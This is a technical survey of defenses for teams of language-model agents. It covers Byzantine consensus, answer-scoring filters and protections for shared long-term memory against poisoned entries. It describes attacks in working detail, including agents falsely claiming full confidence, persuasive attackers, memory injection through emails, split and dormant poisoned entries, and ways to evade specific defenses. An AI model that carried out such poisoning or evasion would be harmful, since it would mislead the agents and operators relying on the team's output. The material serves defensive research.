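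Many real tasks, such as writing a report or recommending a strategy, have no answer key. On open-ended research questions, credibility scoring raised the success rate of Llama 3.2 teams from 1% to 52%. But GPT-4o mini both updated the scores and graded the results, so the teams may have improved mainly at satisfying that judge. An operator without an answer key could have people review a sample of past work. The council needed only about 25 labeled questions, but open-ended work rarely has a fixed set of answers to vote on, and reviewers may disagree about which contributions were good.

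## Filtering messages when at most a known number of agents are bad

Credibility scores need a record of past answers, which a new team does not have. Another group of defenses needs only an upper limit on the number of bad agents, and discards enough messages to cover that limit without identifying the bad agents. These defenses build on Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how computers can agree when some of them behave arbitrarily, whether from error or malice. Researchers call an agent Byzantine if it may behave this way.

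### The one-third bound

The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). In their example, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, if lieutenant 2 is loyal and was told to retreat, lieutenant 2 has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them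 different orders.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders it knows about. If lieutenant 3 lies, the other two lieutenants still have two true reports each. If the commander sends conflicting orders, the three loyal lieutenants all compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. In general, $n$ generals can withstand $m$ traitors only if

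$$n \ge 3m + 1$$

so fewer than a third may be traitors. A team of seven can withstand two.

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that recipients know who sent it, and that they notice when a message is missing. The bound is strict because a traitor can still tell different generals different things. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, lieutenant 1 can ask to see the order that lieutenant 2 received, and the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. But signatures do not help in every setting. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that the one-third bound applies to deterministic protocols when nobody knows in advance how long messages may take to arrive.

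In many debates among language-model agents, everyone reads the same messages, so a bad agent cannot tell its neighbors different things. The greater danger is that the team agrees on a wrong answer, which the bound does not rule out. In the Byzantine generals problem, for example, every loyal lieutenant has to follow a loyal commander's order even if it is mistaken.

A few bad agents can also decide a close vote. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found this flaw in their own protocol. Eight honest agents had split five to three, and two bad agents joined the smaller side to create a tie. The tie-breaking rule then chose the answer that most honest agents had rejected. The researchers fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

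### Agents that fail to agree

The classical proofs assume that honest members follow an exact procedure, but a language model given a prompt may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round it proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

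With no bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Both models are small, so stronger ones may agree more often.

Most failed runs reached the time limit. When Berdoz and colleagues added bad agents to eight honest ones, success became even rarer, but the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result. The stopping rule contributed to this, because if four of twelve agents are bad and refuse to vote to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, and one hesitant honest agent can block a decision. The bad agents in this test did harm even though they had to send the same message to everyone and so could not use the trick behind the one-third bound.

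Warning agents about possible attackers also lowered their success rate when no attacker was present. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention bad agents and in 59.1% when it said that some might be present.

### Trimming extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, improved agreement in a similar number game by filtering what the agents read. Their filter removes the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest proposed numbers before an honest agent makes its next proposal. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 24, 27 and 30, and two bad agents propose 0 and 50. With $f = 2$, the filter leaves 22, 24 and 27.

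If at most $f$ agents are bad, every number that remains after filtering lies within the range of the honest proposals. A bad number above that range could remain only if $f$ other numbers were higher, but those would also have to come from bad agents, bringing the total number of bad agents to $f+1$.

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents running the small model Llama 3.2 3B. They set $f$ to 6 and tested the filter with zero, two and four bad agents. The honest agents agreed in every run with the filter, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without it, respectively, though each figure comes from only ten runs. A generous upper estimate of the number of bad agents was therefore enough for this game. The filter also worked when more than a third of the agents were bad, but the attackers had instructions to push toward extreme values, which are what the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point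 out that bad numbers inside the honest range could get past it.

Written answers cannot be sorted in this way. Xu, Ounis and colleagues note that classical protocols also need honest members to submit identical values, but two agents with the same view rarely write the same text. Comparing embeddings did not solve the problem in their tests. A tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the center of their group, well outside the filter's cutoff of 0.65, while 90% of the subtler attacks fell inside it. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents twenty-fold and made attacks stand out again, so short, structured answers are easier to filter.

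To trim free text, a defense first has to give each answer a score. The result depends heavily on who supplies that score.

### Confidence reported by the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a method that relies on each agent's confidence in its own answer. In one version, the agent states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In the other, a small classifier estimates the confidence from the model's activations. Each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. The team then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

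Zheng and colleagues report that the method works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far beyond the one-third bound. With the activation-based version, the agent team's answer was right on all ten math and all ten safety questions in every graph tested. In the complete graph, all seven agents ended with the right answer.

These "Byzantine" agents were weaker models answering in good faith. In the activation tests, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the other six on the older Llama 3 8B. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. In the complete-graph test with stated confidence, the seven agents averaged 70% on the math questions before they communicated. The six "Byzantine" agents must therefore have averaged at least 65%, even if the strong agent was always right.

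CP-WBFT can exceed the classical bound because agents adopt the answer given with the highest confidence, even if most agents gave a different one. Suppose one agent gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and six give wrong answers with a confidence of 0.6. All six switch to the right answer. But if one of the six claims a confidence of 1.0, everyone adopts its wrong answer, including the agent that was right. CP-WBFT can therefore withstand six agents that are mistaken and unsure, but one agent that lies about its confidence can defeat the version that uses stated confidence.

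Reading confidence from activations makes this lie harder to tell, but the defender needs access to every agent's model. The classifier learned to distinguish right from wrong answers given in good faith, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on agents that were trying to deceive.

### Scores from separate evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer independently and separate evaluator agents rate each answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the ratings, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme ratings move this point much less than they would move an average. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

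This requires an honest majority of evaluators. On one example question with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when Jo and Park added six bad ones. When they added a seventh, it chose the bad worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. The bad evaluators all gave the same ratings while the honest ones disagreed, so the honest ratings probably partly offset each other's effect on the median.

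Honest evaluators can also be wrong. On the same question, they scored one incorrect answer higher than two of the correct ones. The bad worker was easy to spot because its answer contained advertising and altered numbers.

### Scores from the receiver

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let each agent score the messages it receives. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), starts with every agent answering the question $x$ alone and scoring its own answer. The team sets a number $F$, the most bad neighbors that it expects any agent to have. In each round, agent $i$ then does the following:

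1. It sends its current answer $r_i$ to its neighbors $N_i$.
2. It gives each neighbor's answer a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The prompt tells it to solve the problem itself before judging the answer.
3. It finds the neighbors that score below its own answer, $L_i = \{j \in N_i : s_{ij} < s_{ii}\}$, and drops the $F$ lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
4. It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

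The neighbors that remain after the third step are

$$R_i = N_i \setminus \text{bottom}_F(L_i)$$

SAC does not use a sender's stated confidence, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to be certain. Unlike the numerical filter, SAC removes only the lowest scores, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer.

### One round with seven agents

Suppose seven agents all read one another's answers, agents 5, 6 and 7 are bad, and $F = 3$. Agent 1 is honest and gives its own answer a score of 0.80. The table shows what agent 1 does with its neighbors' answers when the bad answers contain obvious errors and when they are persuasive.

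| Neighbor | Score, obvious errors | Result | Score, persuasive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0.75 | Kept | 0.75 | **Dropped** |
| 3 (honest) | 0.70 | Kept | 0.70 | **Dropped** |
| 4 (honest) | 0.65 | Kept | 0.65 | **Dropped** |
| 5 (bad) | 0.60 | Dropped | 0.95 | Kept |
| 6 (bad) | 0.30 | Dropped | 0.90 | Kept |
| 7 (bad) | 0.20 | Dropped | 0.85 | Kept |

When the errors are obvious, all six neighbors score below agent 1, and the three lowest are the bad ones. When the errors are persuasive, only the honest neighbors score below 0.80, so agent 1 drops all of them. It then reads only false answers from its neighbors, and its own answer is its only remaining protection.

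### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for SAC depends on where the bad agents are and how the graph is connected. A set of agents is $F$-local if no agent outside the set has more than $F$ neighbors in it. A large network may therefore contain many bad agents, as long as they are spread out.

A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two nonempty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbors outside its own group. This prevents both groups from closing themselves off from outside agents. In a complete graph of seven agents, the hardest case is a group of three and a group of four. Each member of the smaller group has four neighbors outside it, so the graph is 4-robust, the highest value possible for seven agents. A ring of seven is only 1-robust, because it contains two adjacent stretches of three agents in which no agent has more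 than one neighbor outside its own stretch.

Lee and colleagues show that SAC has two properties if the bad agents are $F$-local and the graph is $(F+1)$-robust. For this result, they count weak but honest agents as bad and call the rest reliable.

- Every answer that an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that this agent gave to any reliable agent's answer.
- After all agents have dropped up to $F$ neighbors each, there is still at least one agent whose messages can reach everyone else, directly or through others.

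For a reliable receiver, the score property follows from counting. If the receiver keeps a bad answer that it scored below its own, it must have dropped $F$ other answers with scores no higher than that bad answer's. It has at most $F$ bad neighbors and kept an answer from one of them, so at least one dropped answer came from a reliable agent. The argument does not extend to a weak agent that scores its own answer below everyone else's, because that agent drops nothing and may keep an answer that it rated far below all the reliable ones.

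Both properties hold even when agent 1 keeps only the three persuasive falsehoods, which score higher than the honest answers. The agent whose messages reach everyone may also be an attacker. The guarantee concerns the scores that receivers give and does not ensure that a high-scoring answer is true.

Older results for agents that exchange numbers give stronger guarantees but require denser graphs. In the W-MSR algorithm, each agent ignores the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values in its neighborhood and averages the rest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) restates a theorem that all normal agents then converge on one value if the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that convergence can fail on some $2F$-robust graphs. With seven agents, the theorem covers only one bad neighbor, while Lee and colleagues'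 condition allows three. SAC can work with fewer links because it does not guarantee that the agents will agree.

### How well receiver scoring works

Lee and colleagues' main tests used seven agents, with $F = 3$ and six rounds. In most of them, four agents ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker one, and one was an attacker. The test on HMMT-25, a set of competition math problems, used four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three attackers. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy before and after communication in the complete graph.

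| Test | Weak agents, SAC | Strong agents, SAC | Strong agents, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 (GPT-4o mini) | 26% → 34% | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5) | 77% → 80% | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 42% → 55% | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| Five common-sense sets (Qwen3-4B) | 50% → 50% | 53% → 56% | 53% → 38% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 67% → 72% | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
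| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol) | none | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

CP-WBFT collapsed because the attackers claimed a confidence of 1.0. SAC prevented most of this damage. But on HMMT-25, the GPT-5.6-sol agents would have kept their score of 100% if they had not communicated. A vote on the first answers would also have been right every time, since four correct agents outnumber three attackers. Communication could therefore only lower the score in this test, and SAC limited the loss to seven points.

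Communication is easier to justify when agents differ in ability. Weak agents improved in four of the five tests that included them, and the strong Qwen3-4B agents also gained three or four points. An operator who knows which agents are strong could get much of this benefit by using only those agents. Lee and colleagues do not compare the final results with a vote on the first answers, so it is unclear how much the discussion itself adds. Six rounds of discussion among seven agents also take 91 model calls instead of seven.

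The attackers were not hard to recognize, because each one replayed an answer that a weak model had given to a different question. Persuasive attackers do more damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one such attacker in a team of four. Accuracy was 69% without an attack and 25% with an attack and no defense. Under attack, a version of W-MSR raised accuracy to 46%, SAC to 37% and CP-WBFT to 32%, while agents trained to resist the attack reached 69%.

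Lee and colleagues identify overconfident receivers as another weakness. An agent that is sure of a wrong answer gives low scores to neighbors that disagree with it, so it discards the corrections it needs.

### When most agents are corrupted

If most agents give the same wrong answer, counting final answers cannot help. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for any rule that uses only final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three of five agents answer D and two answer B. The votes are the same whether two corrupted agents chose B or three chose D. A rule that usually picks D to withstand two corrupted agents will therefore do the same when three are corrupted.

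A team can avoid this limit by using the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. *The Consensus Trap* proposes that the agents take turns writing a single answer. Each adds at most 100 tokens and passes the text on, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the answer is complete. The team writes five such answers, normally at the same time, and votes on them.

Whether this works depends on how much each turn changes the shared reasoning. Let $\mathcal{R}_H$ be the least that an honest turn is expected to reduce the error and $\mathcal{D}_C$ the most that a corrupted turn is expected to increase it. With two honest and three corrupted agents, a full cycle of turns makes progress on average if

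$$2\,\mathcal{R}_H > 3\,\mathcal{D}_C$$

The researchers checked the direction of these changes on 32 algebra questions with Llama 3.3 70B. They measured the log-odds of the right answer over the attacker's, given the text so far. An honest turn added 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn subtracted 0.047, so a full cycle gained about 0.56.

Across five models and six sets of questions, taking turns scored an average of 25.1 points higher than voting when three or four of the five agents were corrupted. With one or two corrupted agents, the two methods scored nearly the same. In the main tests, the corrupted agents' prompts included a confident statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. How much taking turns helped depended on how the models reacted to that statement.

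| Model and task | All five corrupted | Three corrupted, vote | Three corrupted, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, tracking objects | 0.0% | 0.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, algebra | 4.3% | 11.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, algebra | 13.3% | 26.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, algebra | 61.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, tracking objects | 78.1% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

In the last two rows, the "corrupted" agents often ignored the false hint, so a vote already did well. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always followed the hint when working alone, but it usually reached the right answer after reading an honest agent's reasoning. The method therefore relies on corrupted agents still being open to correction.

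A determined attacker could contradict every correction, or write a wrong answer on its first turn and end the text there, since any agent can finish the shared answer. The researchers tested only fixed prompts and questions with checkable answers. On an open-ended task, an honest agent may have no faulty equation or broken rule to point to when it tries to redirect the others.

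## Protecting shared memory from poisoned entries

Some teams share one long-term memory so that each agent can use what the others have learned. An attacker who gets a false entry into this memory can mislead agents that never exchanged a message with the compromised agent. Filters on current messages cannot stop a false entry that an agent saved weeks earlier. Most studies of memory poisoning test a single agent, so there is less evidence about memories that several agents write to.

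### How a poisoned entry gets in and comes back

An agent's long-term memory can hold facts, records of past tasks, and procedures to follow in similar tasks later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to this memory. The agent may follow an instruction in a text to remember something, or an instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. It may also summarize a conversation that no longer fits its context window, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Web pages, emails and tool outputs can influence all four. In tests on two agent systems, about half of the attacks got the attacker's content into memory.

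For each new query, the system typically finds the $k$ stored entries whose embeddings are most similar to the query's and adds them to the agent's prompt. Current systems do not reliably track where entries came from, so the model treats them as trusted knowledge.

Suppose an intake agent, a refund agent and a reporting agent share a memory store. A customer's email contains the sentence "Refunds up to $5,000 no longer need a manager's approval", and the intake agent saves it as company policy. Even if the operator later isolates the intake agent, the refund agent will still find the entry whenever it looks up the approval rules. If it then issues a refund without approval and records it as a successful case, the store will contain a second entry that supports the first.

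AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, achieved a 62% success rate with one poisoned entry in a database of 23,000, according to Sharma (2026) in *SMSR*. It assumed that the attacker could write to the memory store. MINJA, published in 2025, needs only an ordinary user account, because the attacker's queries lead the agent to write the poisoned entries itself.

MINJA's high success rates came from tests in which the memory store held few other entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records and keeps one memory for all its users, trying to make it return another patient's data.

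| Legitimate entries at the start | Entries retrieved per query | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate entries, only two of them about the targeted patient, nearly stopped the attack. Its success rate rose again when the agent retrieved more entries, because poisoned ones that had ranked too low now reached the prompt. The test covered only one pair of patients and ranked entries by how few characters differed from the query. This ranking favored the legitimate entries because the poisoned ones contained a second patient number. Legitimate entries protect the agent when they match the query better than the poisoned ones do. A large store alone is not enough, as AgentPoison's attack with a single poisoned entry shows.

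### Checks when an agent writes

A guard can score each entry before storing it. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks such as whether the agent's code was safe and whether its answer was correct. The score declined as the entry aged, and the agent ignored entries whose scores fell below a threshold.

The results depended heavily on which model did the scoring. With GPT-4o mini, the guard rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

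Time decay does not correct such mistakes. If trust halves every month and the threshold is 0.5, a poisoned entry with a perfect score stays in use for a month, as does a correct entry with the same score. Faster decay shortens the harm but also makes the agent discard correct information sooner.

Sharma's system, SMSR, checks an entry's origin rather than its content. A server uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry's text, session and time, and the agent later ignores entries without a valid code. Attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without this check and never with it. But the code proves only that an entry arrived by the normal route, so the refund rule would get a valid code because the intake agent wrote it.

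### Comparing entries at retrieval

An entry that looks plausible when an agent saves it may stand out next to other entries on the same subject. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use this in a defense that works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several entries, normally four. For each one separately, the model explains how it bears on the query and reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
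2. The system scores how far each chain diverges from the others and discards entries whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. It saves the discarded chains as "lessons" in a separate store.
4. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with similar lessons and revises the plan if it finds any.

In the refund example, three records of past cases might lead to "ask the manager" and the poisoned entry might lead to "pay at once", so the system would discard that entry.

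Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. For a health-records agent under the AgentPoison attack, that figure refers to success at the retrieval stage, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack still succeeded end to end 36% of the time in two of the four configurations, and 13% and 6% of the time in the other two. Against MINJA-style attacks on exam questions, average success fell from about two thirds to about a quarter. Performance on ordinary health-records tasks changed by anywhere from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 11.7.

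Retrieving more entries made A-MemGuard safer, because each additional legitimate entry makes a poisoned one easier to recognize. In one configuration, end-to-end attack success fell from 42% with two entries to 4% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more entries made their agent less safe, because it read everything it retrieved.

This works only while most of the retrieved entries are sound, which Wei and colleagues assume. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by flooding the store with forged entries that agree with one another. In a shared store, infected agents could produce the same effect without further work by the attacker, since each may save its own version of the false claim. The check also needs at least two entries to compare, so the version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory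 poisoning, skips it when the agent retrieves only one. Torres, Shrestha and Misra add in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that the method does not suit stores of plain facts, such as a colleague's new email address, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

Wei and colleagues ran one small test on a team of agents under a misinformation attack. The team completed 80% of its tasks with no defense, 90% with a filter that removes unusual text, and 95% with A-MemGuard. These figures are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, in which case the team completed three more with A-MemGuard than with the filter.

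An attacker may also control one of several memory stores that a team uses. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, compares ways of merging results from two honest stores and one hostile store in a simulation. When the system kept the entries with the highest reported scores, 80% of the results came from the attacker. None came from the attacker when the system ignored those scores and gave each entry $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each store's list. An entry that both honest stores ranked first then outscored anything that only the hostile store returned. Like A-MemGuard, this method works only if the honest sources are in the majority and agree.

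### Voting over random subsets of entries

The second part of SMSR deals with poisoned entries that carry a valid code. It retrieves $m$ candidates, draws $k$ of them at random and has the agent answer from those alone. It repeats this $n$ times with new draws. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. Some defenses for learned communication channels in MARL use similar votes over random subsets of messages.

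If the candidates include $t$ poisoned entries, a draw contains none of them with probability

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

Sharma assumes the worst case, in which every draw with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The probability that at least half of the draws contain one is then

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{\,n-i}$$

This number is SMSR's certificate, an upper limit on the chance that the attack succeeds. The table shows it for 20 candidates and five draws of five entries.

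| Poisoned entries among the 20 | Draws that contain at least one | Certified limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

With one poisoned entry, attacks succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, which was within the limit. When the attacker only sent queries and the agent itself wrote the poisoned entry, SMSR reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85% and needed ten model calls per question instead of one.

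The certificate is useful only if the operator can limit $t$, which nobody can observe directly. Keeping $\delta$ below 10% takes about 19 candidates for every poisoned one. Adding legitimate entries on other subjects to the store does not help, because $t$ counts the poisoned entries among those retrieved for a particular query. Sharma suggests rejecting near-duplicates and limiting how much each user can write. Such limits are harder to set for an agent whose job is to write to the store.

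The published procedure also does not quite match the proof, which assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority to win. With three labels, two malicious answers out of five can tie with two correct ones, and three out of seven can win against two correct answers and two labeled neither. The operator would have to require a strict majority before accepting a label. The judge is another weak point, because Sharma's test questions came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a deployed system would not have. A judge that could recognize malicious answers without these references could reject those answers itself.

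Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which compares the agent's answers with and without memory and uses the one without memory if they differ. It let through about 17 attacks in 450 trials, compared with 36 for SMSR, but it has no certificate. Its fallback would also discard correct entries about company rules that the model could not know otherwise. All of these tests used a single agent. Sharma leaves teams to future work and notes that one agent's output would need its own signature before another agent could store it.

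### Checks before an entry reaches other agents

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, provide the most direct evidence on shared stores. Their teams had eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, with private and shared memories. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry at four points:

| Checkpoint | Possible action |
|---|---|
| An agent writes the entry | Reject it, quarantine it, label it as unverified or store it |
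| An agent retrieves it | Keep it out of the prompt |
| An agent moves it from private to shared memory ("promotion") | Refuse and quarantine it |
| Another agent wants to use it | Refuse if the entry is inactive or outside that agent's permissions |

The first three checkpoints use a risk score from 0 to 1, a sum of eight signals with fixed weights. The entry's source and how it was passed on account for 44% of the total weight. Other signals include instructions in the text, claims that the entry has already been validated, and a poor track record for the agent that wrote it. Computing the score takes only fixed text patterns and arithmetic, with no call to a language model. Promotion has the strictest limit, at 0.34, compared with 0.48 for retrieval and 0.50 for quarantine when an entry is written.

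If the refund rule is recorded as coming from an external email and nothing else about it looks suspicious, its source adds about 0.20 to the score. MAPLE-Guard would therefore let the intake agent keep the rule in private memory. It would still refuse to promote the rule to shared memory, because it blocks external entries there whatever their score. But if the intake agent restates the rule as its own conclusion and the record no longer mentions the email, that block no longer applies.

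The table shows results for two open models with no defense and with MAPLE-Guard. "Success" is the share of tasks with enough correct outputs. "Damage" is the share of honest agents' final outputs that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry.

| Tasks and attack | Success, Qwen3.5-122B | Damage, Qwen3.5-122B | Success, Gemma 4 31B | Damage, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, MINJA | 47% → 90% | 51% → 0.3% | 22% → 56% | 75% → 6% |
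| Long user histories, planted experiences | 54% → 74% | 38% → 0.9% | 38% → 42% | 68% → 0.7% |
| Choosing app actions, AgentPoison | 43% → 100% | 35% → 0.2% | 24% → 95% | 69% → 0% |
| Common-sense questions, prompt injection | 68% → 80% | 38% → 24% | 75% → 79% | 29% → 22% |
| Tool use, tool attack | 80% → 98% | 21% → 5% | 15% → 33% | 84% → 56% |

Defenses that watch messages often missed attacks through shared memory. On app actions with Gemma, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard left success at 24%, the same as with no defense. PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions that screened retrieved entries, sometimes did better than MAPLE-Guard. In the tool attack on Gemma, it raised success to 60% and reduced damage to 32%. On long user histories with Gemma, success was 70% with both PIGuard and MAPLE-Guard, compared with 55% with PIGuard alone and 42% with MAPLE-Guard alone.

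Checking entries at several points worked better than checking them only at retrieval. In a separate set of runs on app actions with Gemma, the full system reached 88% success with 0.1% damage, compared with 65% success and 21.6% damage for retrieval checks alone. On long user histories, removing the promotion check did the most harm, raising damage from 0.9% to 14.5%. This fits with promotion being the point where one agent's bad entry becomes available to all.

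These results depend on knowing whether each task succeeded, which an operator may not know. After each task, MAPLE-Guard raises the trust of every entry used by 0.03 if the task succeeded and lowers it by 0.05 if it failed. The tests used the benchmark's answer key to judge success. Without this feedback, the 88% fell to 68%. Every entry used in a task also gets the same update, so if more than 62.5% of tasks succeed, trust rises on average, even for a poisoned entry that agents have retrieved but that has not yet done harm.

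MAPLE-Guard also needs accurate records of where entries came from, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged records could defeat it. In the common-sense test, the setup used the attackers' known roles to fill in some of the risk information. The benefit was smaller in larger teams, where damage fell from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. Without an attack, the guard changed task success by −1.5 to +7 points.

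### Entries that are harmless alone

An attacker can split a false claim across several entries, each of which would pass a check on its own. One might state that the company has two payment portals, another that the new portal is faster, and a third might give the new portal's address, which belongs to the attacker. An entry can also stay harmless until a particular task comes up. For example, an instruction to copy an outside email address on the monthly report has no effect until an agent sends that report.

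Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases in *MemPoison* to compare these attacks with single harmful entries. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged across ten models.

| Defense | Single harmful entry | Several entries combined | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
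| Language-model judge at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Weighting by source at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Checks at writing and retrieval together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used a single harmful entry, but the other attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Newer models were not safer. Without a defense, GPT-5 had the highest overall attack success rate of the ten models, at 67%.

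To show that entries act together, Gao and colleagues removed them from the prompt and measured how much the response changed. With $\Delta_i$ for the change after removing entry $i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change after removing both $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

If two entries contribute to the harm independently, $\Omega$ is zero. If the harm requires both, removing either one or both stops it, so all three changes equal 1 and $\Omega$ is 1. In the tests with combined entries, $\Omega$ averaged 0.18. A check that reads one entry at a time cannot detect this interaction.

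The attack fails unless the agent retrieves all the parts together. In stores that check entries when they are written, the agent did not do so in 39% of the combined attacks. When it did, 84% of the attacks succeeded. Better retrieval of related entries therefore makes a memory more useful but also makes this attack more effective.

Random subsets reverse this trade-off. If SMSR draws five of 20 entries, a draw contains three particular entries less than 1% of the time, so it would almost never include every part of an attack split across three entries. It would just as rarely include all three legitimate entries needed for a correct answer. Stricter checks when entries are written can also reject legitimate information, since the statement about two payment portals may be true and useful. One filter that rejects text a model finds improbable lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94% to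 61% and still let 59% of attacks through.

Gao and colleagues found that entries arriving through another agent's message or a tool's output corrupted behavior more often than entries from the user, though they did not follow entries through a whole team. Writes from other agents therefore deserve at least as much checking as a user's.

### Tracing and removing derived entries

Deleting a poisoned entry does not delete what agents have made from it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment, SkillJack, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through learned procedures continued after the original records were gone. In the refund example, the reporting agent may have included the false rule in a policy summary, and the refund agent may have built a procedure on it.

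Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, designed a shared store for several agents that records which entries each new entry came from. A new entry remains a draft until it passes checks on its evidence, its validity period, conflicts with other entries and the status of its sources. The system also blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are pending. If an operator or agent later revokes an entry, MemTX follows the recorded links and treats each derived item according to its type:

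| Derived item | Repair |
|---|---|
| A conclusion that an order qualifies for a refund | Revoke it |
| A policy summary, profile or shared copy | Quarantine it until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| An action that the team can still reverse | Record that someone must reverse it |
| A refund that cannot be reversed | Record the loss |

A computer check of 5.5 million possible states of a small store found no case in which the repair missed a recorded descendant. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever of five models the agents used. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and focused mainly on faulty tool results, outdated updates and conflicting writes, so the results are weaker evidence of how MemTX would perform against a determined attacker.

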